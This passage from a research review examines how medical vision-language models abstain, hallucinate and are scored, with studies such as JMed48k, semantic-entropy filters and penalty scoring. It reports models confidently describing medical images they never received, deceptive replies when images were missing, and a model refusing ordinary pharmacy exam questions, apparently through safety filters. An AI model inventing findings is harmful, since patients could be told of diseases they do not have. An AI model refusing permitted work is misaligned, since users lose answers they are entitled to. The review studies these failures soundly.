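The method costs about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o, including $0.61 for the 210 comparisons between answers. The researchers consider this affordable. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group, as Farquhar and colleagues do, could lower the cost. Running the steps in parallel takes about six seconds, twice as long as a single request.

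The abstract says the method "enables reliable hallucination detection", which is too strong for a filter that missed half of GPT-4.1's errors. The discussion more cautiously calls the work a proof of concept and the results a best case, because someone had already chosen the most informative slice of each hospital scan.

### Wrong answers that don't change

Consistency can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. In one VQA-Med 2019 example, GPT-4o wrongly answered "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such cases, which they regard as a separate problem with different causes.

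Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, call the problem "stable wrongness" and find it common in yes/no questions. They tested seven open general-purpose and medical models on three sets of questions about medical images. When they removed the image, blacked it out or swapped it for an unrelated medical image, accuracy fell from 76% to between 54% and 56%, close to guessing. The models' average confidence fell only from 0.87 to 0.79 without an image, and it rose to 0.90 with the wrong image.

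The models also gave the same answer as before in 57% to 62% of cases. That is weaker evidence than the confidence figures, because about half of the answers to yes/no questions would match by chance.

On these questions, semantic entropy ranked right answers above wrong ones 55.5% of the time, barely better than chance. A user willing to accept a 5% error rate could get answers to only 3.7% of the questions on average, rising to 14.2% at a 10% error rate. Yes/no questions are hard for the method because their answers can take only two meanings. But medical tests often use them because they are easy to grade, so the weakness matters for evaluation.

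Wu and colleagues propose an alternative score that measures whether an answer depends on the image. It compares the probability of the model's answer given the real image with the probability when the image is missing, black, noisy or blurred. If the answer stays just as likely without a usable image, the score flags it as risky. The score ranked right answers above wrong ones 73.6% of the time, and at a 5% error rate it let the model answer 31.9% of the questions. The comparison with semantic entropy isn't quite even, because the new score is trained on questions with known answers and semantic entropy doesn't need them. The new score also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't provide.

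*EVADE* (2026) describes another filter that rechecks the image, but this one requires no training. The model chooses a region to zoom in on, and the system compares the answer from the close-up with the answer from the whole image. Depending on whether they match, it commits to the answer, tries to reconcile the two, or abstains. Rechecking should help when the model missed a small detail, but probably less when its answer comes from the wording of the question, which is the same both times.

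### Guaranteeing an error rate

A hospital choosing a threshold would want some assurance that the error rate will hold for future patients. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) calculated how many answers a hospital could accept with that assurance, using five general-purpose open models and nine ways of scoring confidence. Their procedure tries 100 thresholds on local questions with known answers and keeps the most permissive one for which, with 95% confidence, the error rate among accepted answers is below a chosen limit.

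The simpler approach picks the threshold that stays under the limit on the local questions, without a guarantee for new ones. With a limit of 20%, it exceeded the limit on new questions in 409 of 778 cases. The procedure with the statistical guarantee exceeded it in one of 210, but accepted far fewer answers. With confidence scores developed on everyday images and one guarantee covering all five models, it accepted at most 11.5% of answers on SLAKE and none on PathVQA. For individual models, the share reached up to 54.6% on SLAKE. Retraining one of the scores on medical questions raised the share under the five-model guarantee to 37.6% on SLAKE. With a limit of 5%, no answers qualified on any test.

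The study also independently supports the case-mix explanation. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the question text and some information about the test, whether a model's answer would be right. The classifier did not see the image or the answer. On SLAKE, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the best of the nine scores. It also beat all nine on the other two tests, though it had the advantage of learning from medical questions, which the scores had not. A score can therefore seem to detect errors well largely because it tracks which types of question a model tends to get wrong.

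However, recognizing the type of question was not enough to find answers that a hospital could safely accept. With the text classifier, 13.3% of the answers on SLAKE qualified at the 20% limit, and none did on the other two tests. With the retrained score, which draws on the model's internal processing of the image and question, some answers qualified on all three. Khanmohammadi and colleagues recommend comparing any new confidence score with a text-only classifier. That comparison would also have been useful for the entropy filter.

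The guarantee applies only to questions like the ones used to set the threshold. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts receiving a different mix of cases, it has to label a new set of questions and choose the threshold again.

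## Japanese licensing questions with the image removed

Wienholt and colleagues could check the answers that the entropy filter withheld, because the model had already given them. When the model itself declines, there is no answer to check, so the evaluator has to ask again. The JMed48k study, which released a collection of Japanese licensing exam questions in May 2026, did this with questions whose images had been removed. It scored the declined questions in three ways, and the choice of scoring method can move GPT-5 mini from first place to sixth.

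### Each question asked twice

JMed48k contains 48,862 questions from 11 national exams for health professions, set between 2005 and 2025. The researchers tested models on the five most recent years available for each exam, which gave 12,484 questions with a usable official answer. Of these, 2,579 had images, and most of those came from the exams for dentists (771), physicians (568) and pharmacists (430). Radiology scans were the main image type in only 482 of the questions with images. The others mostly showed clinical photographs, charts or diagrams.

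Twenty models answered each of the 2,579 questions twice, once with its images and once without. The prompt text was the same both times. It didn't mention that an image was missing or offer a way to decline. The image effect is a model's accuracy with images minus its accuracy without them.

GPT-5 got 53.2% of the questions right both with and without the image, 26.6% only with it, 3.7% only without it, and 16.6% wrong both times. Its image effect was 22.9 points (26.6 − 3.7), the difference between its accuracy with the image (79.7%) and without it (56.8%). The eight specialist medical models gained little from the images, with effects ranging from −1.0 to +7.5 points.

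The effect also depends on how much the question text reveals. Commercial models gained 39.8 points from images on the exam for public health nurses, where nearly all the images are charts or tables, but only 5.7 on the exam for physicians, where the question often describes the patient in detail. On questions about radiology scans, they answered 68.1% correctly without the scan and 77.3% with it. In some tests, a model may not need the image at all. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model that beat radiologists on a set of chest X-ray questions.

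### When declining is the right response

One question in the physicians' exam shows a chest CT scan and asks which part of the heart is abnormal, with no other information about the patient. When the scan is removed, a model should say that it is missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead replied that the left atrium was markedly enlarged, when the correct answer is the right ventricle. Another question shows a chart of kidney disease severity and asks which measurement defines its categories A1 to A3. Any textbook gives the answer, so declining to answer without the chart would be excessive.

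Without images, GPT-5 declined to answer 289 questions (11.2%) and GPT-5 mini declined 524 (20.3%). Each of these replies was correctly formatted, with an empty answer field and an explanation, for example that the attached figure was not provided. The researchers call the replies "calibrated refusals", but they are abstentions because the stated reason is missing evidence.

The main results count every non-answer as wrong, so no model can raise its score by skipping difficult questions. This rule is sensible when the exam includes its images, but in the run without images, each abstention lowers accuracy and so enlarges the image effect. If GPT-5 had declined all 2,579 questions in that run, its image effect would have been 79.7 points, even though it can answer more than half of them correctly from the text alone.

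The problem is clearest in 185 questions whose answer options are themselves images. Declining is most clearly right on these questions when the images are removed, but this rule counts it as wrong. Without the images, GPT-5 mini scored 8.1% and Gemma 4 31B scored 6.5%, because both declined many of the questions. Random guessing would score 20.4%.

The paper reports a refusal rate of essentially zero for all models outside the GPT-5 family, but it also describes a less consistent pattern in Gemma 4. On 121 questions with images as options, about 22% of Gemma's replies were empty and another 22% contained short phrases such as "cannot determine without image". That is about 53 replies, or 2% of the full 2,579 questions, not counting any refusals on the other questions. The researchers didn't correct Gemma's image effect of +14.7 points for these replies, so it is probably a little too high.

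### Three image effects from the same replies

For the two GPT-5 models, the researchers also calculated the image effect after dropping the declined questions from both runs, and after assigning those questions the accuracy from a forced guess. The last row of the table adds the result of counting them all as correct, the opposite extreme from counting them as wrong.

| Treatment of the declined questions | Accuracy it assumes on them without images (GPT-5 / GPT-5 mini) | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
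|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 0% / 0% | +22.9 | +23.1 |
| Filled in with forced-guess accuracy | 25.0% / 24.5% | +20.1 | +18.1 |
| Dropped | 53% / 54% | +17.0 | +12.2 |
| Counted as right | 100% / 100% | +11.7 | +2.8 |

Filling in the declined questions means multiplying the share declined by the forced-guess accuracy and subtracting the result from the first row. This gives 23.1 − 0.203 × 24.5 = 18.1 for GPT-5 mini and 22.9 − 0.112 × 25.0 = 20.1 for GPT-5.

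Counting abstentions as wrong gives GPT-5 mini the largest image effect of the 20 models, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+20.4). Replacing abstentions with guesses puts Gemini 2.5 Pro first and GPT-5 mini third. Excluding the declined questions moves GPT-5 mini down to sixth (+12.2), behind two open models, Gemma 4 (+14.7) and GLM-4.6V (+13.1).

Why does dropping the questions have such a large effect? The overall figure is an average of the effect on answered questions and the effect on declined ones, weighted by how many there are of each. For GPT-5,

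22.9 = 0.888 × 17.0 + 0.112 × x,

so x is about 70 points. Since the declined questions count as 0% right without images, GPT-5 must have got about 70% of them right with the images. The same calculation gives about 66% for GPT-5 mini. When forced to guess without the images, the models got only about a quarter right, so the images were worth about 45 points to GPT-5 on the declined questions and 41 to GPT-5 mini.

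Dropping these questions therefore removes the ones where the image helps most. It gives the same result as assuming the models would have got more than half of them right without the image, which the forced guesses contradict. The researchers argue that both alternatives represent the use of visual evidence better than counting abstentions as wrong. Their argument is convincing for the filled-in figures, but the figures with questions dropped are too low. For GPT-5, the figure with questions dropped is further from the filled-in estimate than the original figure is.

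Counting abstentions as wrong still shows how many right answers a user loses when the image fails to upload, which is 23.1 per 100 questions for GPT-5 mini. The filled-in figure better measures how much information the model gets from the image, because it compares an answer given with the image to one given without it.

### Asking again with permission to guess

For the forced-guess test, the researchers sent 746 declined questions back to the models without images and told them to give their best guess even if the figure wasn't visible. GPT-5 gave a readable answer to 250 of its 260 questions and GPT-5 mini to 475 of its 486. The paper reports accuracies of 25.0% and 24.5%, respectively, and compares them with about 20% for random guessing.

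The paper describes these as accuracies on answered questions, but no whole number of right answers out of 250 gives 25.0%, and none out of 475 gives 24.5%. The figures do fit 65 out of 260 and 119 out of 486, so the remaining non-answers seem to have counted as wrong even in the forced-guess test. Leaving them out would give 26.0% and 25.1%, which lowers the filled-in image effects by only about 0.1 points.

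After the test, an update to the program that reads the replies raised the question totals to 289 and 524, so at least 67 declined questions were never tested. Even if the models had guessed all 67 correctly, the image effects would still have been +19.3 and +17.0.

Without the test, an evaluator could have said only that GPT-5 mini's image effect was somewhere between 2.8 and 23.1 points.

### Uncertainty or excess caution

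The researchers conclude that the abstentions reflect uncertainty rather than excessive caution about safety. Without images, GPT-5 correctly answered 64.0% of the questions it attempted, and GPT-5 mini 61.7%. If excessive caution had caused the abstentions, the models' forced guesses should have been about as accurate. They were nearly 40 points less accurate, so the models had little useful information about the questions they had declined to answer.

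GPT-5 got 13 more questions right than the 52 expected by chance, and GPT-5 mini got 22 more than the expected 97. Both differences are slightly larger than luck would usually produce. The models may have known the answers to about 6% of the questions and guessed the rest. Or they may have had a weak hint on every question. Ruling out one of five options and guessing among the other four gives 25% right on average.

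The 20% baseline is also approximate. Some questions have four options, which raises chance to 25%. More than a fifth of the questions in the wider evaluation set require selecting two or more options, and choosing two out of five at random is correct only 10% of the time. An instruction to choose one answer wouldn't help with those questions either. How far the models were above chance depends on the mix of formats among the questions they declined.

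The wording of the test could also have lowered the scores. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did much worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when given only the question. In the second case, models often describe an image they never received and base their answer on it. If GPT-5 behaves similarly, it might have scored above 25.0% had it answered the first time. Each extra 10 points of accuracy on the declined questions would lower the image effect by 1.1 points for GPT-5 and 2.0 for GPT-5 mini.

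Pokrywka and colleagues avoided both problems in their test on Polish exams. Each question has five options and one right answer, so chance is exactly 20%. They removed the image without telling the model and instructed it to return exactly one letter. On the 140 questions that depend mainly on the image, GPT-5.6 scored 73.6% with the image and 54.3% without it. This design doesn't test whether the model would have declined to answer if allowed.

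Low accuracy on forced guesses also doesn't show why a model declined, because a model following a rule to decline whenever an attachment is missing would do just as badly on questions that need the attachment. There is some reason to suspect that declining is a learned habit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company removed images and other important content from requests during training and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. On a set of questions about charts with the images removed, 9% of GPT-5's replies were deceptive, compared with 87% for the older o3. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) argues that models usually answer such questions because standard training data contain no examples with missing images.

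GPT-5 can't have followed a rule of declining every question with a missing image, because it answered 89% of the JMed48k questions without their images. It mainly declined questions it was unlikely to get right. That selectivity supports the researchers' view better than the low accuracy alone, although the model could also have been reacting to the wording. A question that only says "the image is shown" and asks for a diagnosis is easy to recognize as unanswerable without the image. Both explanations could be true, since a model may learn when to abstain by being trained to admit that something is missing.

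GPT-5 got about 686 questions right only with the image. Without the image, it declined about 201 of them and answered the other 485 incorrectly. GPT-5 mini declined nearly half of the corresponding questions, about 345 of 714. Some of these answers may have changed by chance, but GPT-5 clearly answered many questions that it should have declined, so calling it "calibrated" is still too generous. The forced-guess test can't detect this failure to decline because it includes only the questions that the model declined.

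### Refusals when the image is there

The test also doesn't show why a model declines a question that comes with its image. The model then has the evidence, so a safety rule is a more likely explanation. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), for example, tested four models on one of the same licensing exams, the pharmacists' exam of February 2022, using all 345 questions with the figures included. Claude Fable 5 declined 101 questions. It got 241 of the other 244 right, so its accuracy was 98.8% on attempted questions and 69.9% overall.

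Fable 5 declined 18 of 20 biology questions and 29 of 40 pharmacology questions, but none of the 95 on pharmacy practice. The researchers suspect that filters for dangerous biological and chemical content blocked ordinary exam questions, though they couldn't inspect the filters.

The other three models made only 3, 6 and 11 errors on the whole exam, so they correctly answered at least 98, 95 and 90 of the 101 questions that Fable 5 declined. This shows that the questions were answerable, although the models may have seen this public exam in training. If Fable 5 could have answered them too, counting them as wrong would greatly understate its knowledge of pharmacy, and crediting it with 25% of them would be almost as misleading.

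Forcing a guess would settle this only if the model gave one, and it may not. When Okonkwo and colleagues reworded refused RareBench questions, most were refused again. The 25% from JMed48k therefore applies only to those two models, on those questions, without images, so an evaluator can't use it to fill in refusals from another test.

### The same accuracy with 500 fewer wrong answers

Grok 4.20 and GPT-5 mini had almost the same accuracy on the questions with the images removed, but GPT-5 mini declined to answer a fifth of them and Grok declined almost none. The counts below are recomputed from the published percentages.

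| Model, without images | Right | Wrong | Declined | Attempted accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1,269 | 786 | 524 | 61.7% | 49.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1,279 | 1,300 | About 0 | 49.6% | 49.6% |

The models had similar overall accuracy when the image was missing, but Grok gave over 500 more wrong answers. A doctor who looked only at overall accuracy would not see this risk of getting a wrong answer when an image fails to upload.

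OpenAI reports an even larger contrast on the text-only SimpleQA questions. GPT-5 mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, leaving about half unanswered. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. Its overall accuracy was slightly higher, but it was wrong almost three times as often.

Whether GPT-5 mini should have guessed depends on how serious an error is. At its forced-guess accuracy of 24.5%, answering all 524 declined questions would have added about 128 right answers and 396 wrong ones. In an exam with no penalty for errors, that would raise its score by 5 points. With a penalty, guessing helps only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a third of the credit for a right one. A wrong diagnosis based on a scan the model never received would usually warrant a much larger penalty.

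## Tests that invite or train models to decline, and how to score them

The prompt in the JMed48k study offered no way to decline, but the two GPT-5 models sometimes declined anyway. Other tests do offer the option. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 2,501 medical questions from six datasets, first as usual and then with "ABSTAIN" as an extra answer option.

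All the questions are text, so the results can't show whether a model can detect when an image is too poor to answer from. The questions consist of case histories, exam questions and written test results, and ask for answers such as a diagnosis, a treatment or a disease code. The models had to choose an option without first reasoning in writing. They included general-purpose and medical language models, as well as Jev (a commercial model that scores a list of options instead of writing text) and ten models with a similar design.

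### Skipping hard questions or answering better

An abstain option can raise a model's attempted accuracy in two ways. The model may skip questions it would have got wrong, or it may answer the remaining ones better. To separate these effects, Du and colleagues compare the accuracy on retained questions (those the model still answers when it can abstain) with two baselines from the original run:

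gain over all questions = accuracy with the option on retained questions − original accuracy on all questions

gain on the same questions = accuracy with the option on retained questions − original accuracy on those retained questions

The gain over all questions includes the benefit of skipping hard ones. Comparing both accuracies on the same questions removes that benefit.

| Model | Mean abstention rate | Original accuracy, all | Original accuracy, retained | Accuracy with the option, retained | Gain over all | Gain on the same |
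|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13 | 4.5% | 74.9% | 75.5% | 75.2% | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.3% | 72.9% | 73.4% | 74.1% | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Gemma4-31B | 4.2% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 80.7% | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.1% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 64.0% | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| StartLux-27B | 5.6% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 78.2% | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Kev-4B | 23.9% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 67.9% | +4.1 | −1.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 41.3% | 65.7% | 70.5% | 71.4% | +5.7 | +1.0 |

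(Gains are in percentage points, and rounding makes some differ by 0.1.)

When Kev-4B was allowed to decline, its accuracy rose from 63.8% on all questions to 67.9% on the ones it answered. Without that option, it had scored 68.9% on those same questions. Skipping the others therefore added about 5 points, and worse answers to the rest took away 1 point. Across the study, 17 of the 23 models scored higher on the questions they answered than they had on the full set, but only seven improved when both scores covered the same questions.

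Many of these changes are too small to mean anything. Each dataset counts equally in the averages, and the smallest has only 41 questions, so one changed answer there moves the average by 0.4 points. Jev's 0.3-point gain and 0.3-point loss are both smaller than that.

Weighting the datasets equally also understates how much some models declined. Kimi-K2.6's abstention rate averages 41.3% across the six datasets, but it declined 1,727 of the 2,501 questions, or 69%. Two of the datasets have 1,000 questions each and the other four have 501 between them, so at least 1,226 of the declined questions came from the two large datasets. Kimi had originally got all but 115 of the 2,000 questions in those two datasets right, so it withheld at least 1,111 right answers. Yet its gain over all questions was the second largest in the study. By a similar calculation, Jev-1.13 had originally got at least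 157 of its 260 declined questions right.

Jev's probabilities identified reliable answers better than its abstentions did. Du and colleagues also had it judge each option separately, and kept only answers with a normalized probability of at least 0.90. On the study's full set of 8,742 questions, this threshold kept 18.8% of Jev-1.13's answers, and 97.0% of those were right. That accuracy partly reflects which questions remained, since at least 70% of the retained answers came from two datasets on which Jev scores above 94%.

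When the researchers replaced the right option with "none of the above" on 2,382 questions, 21 of the 23 models lost accuracy. D3-27B, the most accurate model overall, fell from 82.5% to 67.0%. MedGemma-4B fell from 59.3% to 4.7%, which means it picked a wrong option almost every time.

### Diagnoses without an image

A more basic problem can arise when a vision-language model receives no image at all. Asadi and colleagues call it a "mirage" when a model describes an image it never received without expressing doubt. They wrote visual questions in 20 categories and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, every model gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions evaluators often add to prompts, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

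The invented images tend to show disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a nonexistent chest X-ray, brain MRI, electrocardiogram, pathology slide and skin photo, 200 times each. It often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but diseases together outnumbered both. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photo failed to upload could be told they have cancer.

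Accuracy is a poor way to detect models that answer when they should decline. Across six standard tests, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed, and the medical tests were among the easiest to answer without images. To detect this behavior, a test needs questions for which declining is the only right response.

### Training a model to decline

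Ahmed and colleagues built such a test in October 2026, along with a method for training models to pass it. Every question appears in four versions: with its own image, with a black image, with another image of the same kind (a different patient's chest X-ray, for instance), and with an image from an unrelated field. The model should answer the first version correctly and say it can't answer the other three. The questions come from ten fields, including chest X-rays, pathology slides, documents and video frames. Before training the model to respond this way, they teach the component that passes image information to the language model to match questions with the right images.

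The team applied the method in 15 training runs on ten open models. Before training, the models gave mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of the black or wrong images in a held-out test of 1,000 questions. After training, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%.

The improvement depends heavily on what is wrong with the image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, mirages fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on unrelated ones, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind. This last case is the most worrying for a hospital, where a mix-up would probably involve another patient's scan. The remaining errors were most common on chest X-rays.

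The trained models also declined more questions that came with the right image. The researchers call this false abstention. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, ranging from 3.5% to 25.0% across runs that differed only in their random seed. Instructing the untrained model to abstain when necessary led to more false abstention than training did. In a smaller development test, the instruction cut mirages to 7.0% but produced 38.0% false abstention.

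Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a model could learn the same thing from any examples of refusal. They kept the wording of the refusals but attached it to unanswerable questions about valid images. The table compares training on these generic examples with training on the full set of examples. All rows use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 500 development questions and no preparatory stage.

| Training examples | Mirages on black or wrong images | False abstention | Accuracy on valid images |
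|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Valid images and generic refusals | 77.3% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| All four versions of each question | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

Training on generic refusals did not teach the model to check whether it had the right image. The model gave more mirages than it had before any training, though fewer than after training on valid images alone. An evaluator who tested only on valid images would still prefer it to the model trained on all four versions, because it is 5 points more accurate and almost never declines.

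The mirage rates are probably too high. Another AI model judged the replies, and in a check against human labels, only about 60% of the replies it flagged were mirages. The configurations that people checked ranked in the same order under the human labels.

### One score for answering and declining

A test of declining has the opposite weakness, since a model can pass it by declining everything. In an extreme example from *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (November 2026) tested LLaVA 1.6, a small open model, on answerable and unanswerable questions about everyday images. A prompt that encouraged it to abstain raised its accuracy on unanswerable questions, where declining counts as right, from 33.2% to 93.8%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 6.1%.

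A simple average of the two accuracies would rise from 35.4% to 50.0% and make the prompt look like a success. Hasanov and colleagues use the harmonic mean instead:

harmonic mean = 2 × answerable × unanswerable / (answerable + unanswerable).

With the prompt, the harmonic mean is 2 × 6.1 × 93.8 / 99.9, or 11.5%, compared with 35.2% without it. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, and a model that always answers or always declines scores zero. The paper's own method, which adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more likely to abstain, reached 38.7%.

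For tests that pair each answerable question with an unanswerable variant, the paper also reports a paired score, which it calls dual accuracy. A model earns credit for a pair only if it answers the solvable question correctly and declines the other. Suppose a test has 100 pairs, and a model gets 40 of the answerable questions right and correctly declines 50 of the unanswerable ones. The harmonic mean of these two rates is 44.4% regardless of which pairs the successes fall in, but the paired score varies. If the successes fall on pairs independently, as they would if the model declined at random, the paired score will be about 20%. If all 40 right answers belong to pairs whose other question the model declined, it will be 40%.

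(Some of the published paired scores don't fit the accuracies beside them. With the abstention prompt, LLaVA scored 73.8% on solvable questions and 87.2% on variants whose answer options didn't fit the question. It must then have got both right in at least 61.0% of pairs, but the paper gives 50.5%. The paired score presumably follows a stricter rule or covers different questions.)

Two of the training runs by Ahmed and colleagues show why the evaluator needs both kinds of question. Both used InternVL3-8B, with different random seeds. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

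| InternVL3-8B | Accuracy on valid images | Black or wrong images without a mirage | Simple average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.9% | 29.3% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| First run | 49.6% | 86.5% | 68.1% | 63.0% |
| Second run | 35.9% | 97.1% | 66.5% | 52.4% |

The second run has the lowest mirage rate of all 15, but it declined to answer on 44.3% of the valid images, compared with 6.2% for the first. Attempted accuracy leaves out these declined questions. If the published accuracies count them as wrong, the second run was right on about 64% of the valid images it answered and the first on about 53%. The second run therefore looks better on attempted accuracy and mirage rate, but considerably worse on the harmonic mean.

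The harmonic mean has drawbacks too. It gives answerable and unanswerable questions equal weight, even if only one upload in a thousand fails. On answerable questions, it also penalizes a wrong answer and a refusal equally.

### Charging for wrong answers

Penalty scoring distinguishes between them. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. Suppose the probability that a model's answer is right is p. The expected score for answering is

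p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p).

Declining scores 0, so answering pays only if p is greater than k(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + k) > k, or

p > k/(1 + k).

With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of score, called Effective Reliability, for questions about everyday images. The score gives partial credit when only some human annotators agree with an answer, and the paper reports results for penalties of 1, 10 and 100 for a wrong answer. A model gets its best possible score, equal to its ordinary accuracy, by declining exactly the questions it would get wrong.

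The best models tested had over 70% accuracy when they answered every question. But when they used their own probabilities to decide when to abstain, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions while keeping errors to 1% of answers. Adding a separate component that predicted whether an answer was right raised the share one model could answer at that error rate from 6.8% to 15.6%. With a penalty of 100 for each wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only at 99% confidence or higher, so the models would also leave most questions unanswered under that scoring rule.

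Ordinary accuracy is the case where k is zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, which helps explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. In their comparison, a model that always guesses scores higher on most standard tests than an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure, so developers who select models by those scores will tend to favor the one that guesses. They think adding a few special tests for false statements won't change this, because the main tests will still reward guessing.

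The arithmetic is certain, but how strongly test scores influence the models is less clear. GPT-5 mini declined a fifth of the JMed48k questions without images, which somewhat lowered its accuracy, so developers don't always train for the highest score.

Some evaluators tell models the scoring rule. Epoch AI's version of *SimpleQA Verified* describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers, which fits a score based on accuracy. For AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions scored from −100 to 100, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) chose the equivalent of k = 1, so a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero.

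Stating the penalty in the prompt also tests whether a model can adjust how often it abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, did this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's general-knowledge questions. They expressed each penalty as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive. For example, 75% credit is equivalent to a penalty of 3. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so declining every question would have scored higher.

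In the same experiment, the researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When the prompt said nothing about scoring, this check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so an accuracy ranking would discourage its use. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the models did better with the check than without it at every penalty. (At zero penalty, they used the second answer to choose the better of the two instead of abstaining.)

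### When the entropy filter pays off

The semantic-entropy filter for radiology questions poses the same choice on a larger scale. Without it, GPT-4o gave 365 right answers and 341 wrong ones. With the strict threshold, it gave 255 right and 79 wrong. The filter wins if

255 − 79k > 365 − 341k,

which simplifies to 262k > 110. So k must exceed about 0.42. A hospital that considers a wrong answer even half as bad as a right one is good should therefore prefer the filtered model.

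The same result follows from the answers the filter removed. Withholding answers raises the score when their accuracy is below k/(1 + k). GPT-4o had got 29.6% of the removed answers right, so withholding them raises the score only if k is above about 0.42. This calculation works for any set of declined questions if the evaluator knows how the model would have answered. Jev-1.13 had originally got at least 60% of its declined questions right, so declining them raises the score only if k is above about 1.5.

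The lenient threshold is better than no filter from k = 0.21 upward, and the strict threshold is better than the lenient one from k = 0.81 upward. The next table shows GPT-4o's total score on the 706 questions for several penalties.

| Setting | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 365 | 194.5 | 24 | −658 | −3,045 |
| Lenient filter | 329 | 244 | 159 | −181 | −1,371 |
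| Strict filter | 255 | 215.5 | 176 | 18 | −535 |
| Declining everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outscoring the unfiltered model is a weak test, because above a penalty of about 3.2, even the strictly filtered model scores less than a model that never answers.

The case for consulting GPT-4o is weaker still on the 331 questions that ask for an abnormality or a diagnosis, where the strict filter left 18 right answers and 22 wrong ones. The score, 18 − 22k, becomes negative once k exceeds 0.82, so the model is worth consulting on these questions only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good.

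Penalty scoring can also make a high rate of false abstention look more reasonable. InternVL3-8B's second training run declined 38 percentage points more of the valid images than the first, but its accuracy was only about 14 points lower. The other 24 points were wrong answers that it no longer gave. On valid images, the second run therefore scores higher if k is above roughly 0.56, the reverse of the ranking by harmonic mean. (This is approximate, because one grader judged accuracy and another judged abstention.)

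### Who should set k

Whitehead and colleagues let whoever deploys the system set the penalty for a wrong answer, because how much an error matters depends on how the system is used. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues likewise say that the value of a response is subjective and depends on context. They note that OpenAI only ranks the outcomes, placing a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Penalties of 1, 10 or 100 are convenient round numbers, not estimates of harm to patients.

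The hospital and its clinicians should choose the penalty k, rather than the company selling the model, because they know what happens after a wrong answer. They should choose it before they see the scores. With k at 0.2, unfiltered GPT-4o narrowly beats both filtered versions, and with k at 1 the version with the strict filter comes first. A vendor that has seen these results could pick whichever penalty favors its product.

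One value of k, the penalty for a wrong answer, will probably not be enough. Missing a cancer can delay treatment, while a false alarm may lead to another scan or an unnecessary biopsy. Naming the wrong imaging plane may do no harm, because the radiologist can see the plane. The penalty also depends on how the answer is used. If a radiologist checks every answer against the image, many errors will be caught, and a lower k is justified. If the answer goes straight to a patient, k should be much higher.

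A hospital can instead limit the error rate, for example to 20% of accepted answers. That may be easier to explain to staff than a penalty, but it allows answers that a penalty would rule out. A penalty of 4 requires 80% confidence in each answer, whereas a limit applies to the average, so a model that answers many easy questions correctly can stay within it even if some of its other answers are little better than guesses.

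Scoring a declined question as zero also assumes that declining costs nothing. In a hospital, someone else then has to read the image, and the patient may have to wait. Whitehead and colleagues mention earlier work that suggested a negative score for abstaining, but they chose zero so that a model that abstains perfectly would score the same as its accuracy. Suppose each declined question costs d points. Answering now pays if p − k(1 − p) > −d, so the threshold becomes

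p > (k − d)/(1 + k).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, deducting half a point for declining lowers the confidence required to answer from 75% to 62.5%. If declining loses as many points as a wrong answer, the model should always answer.

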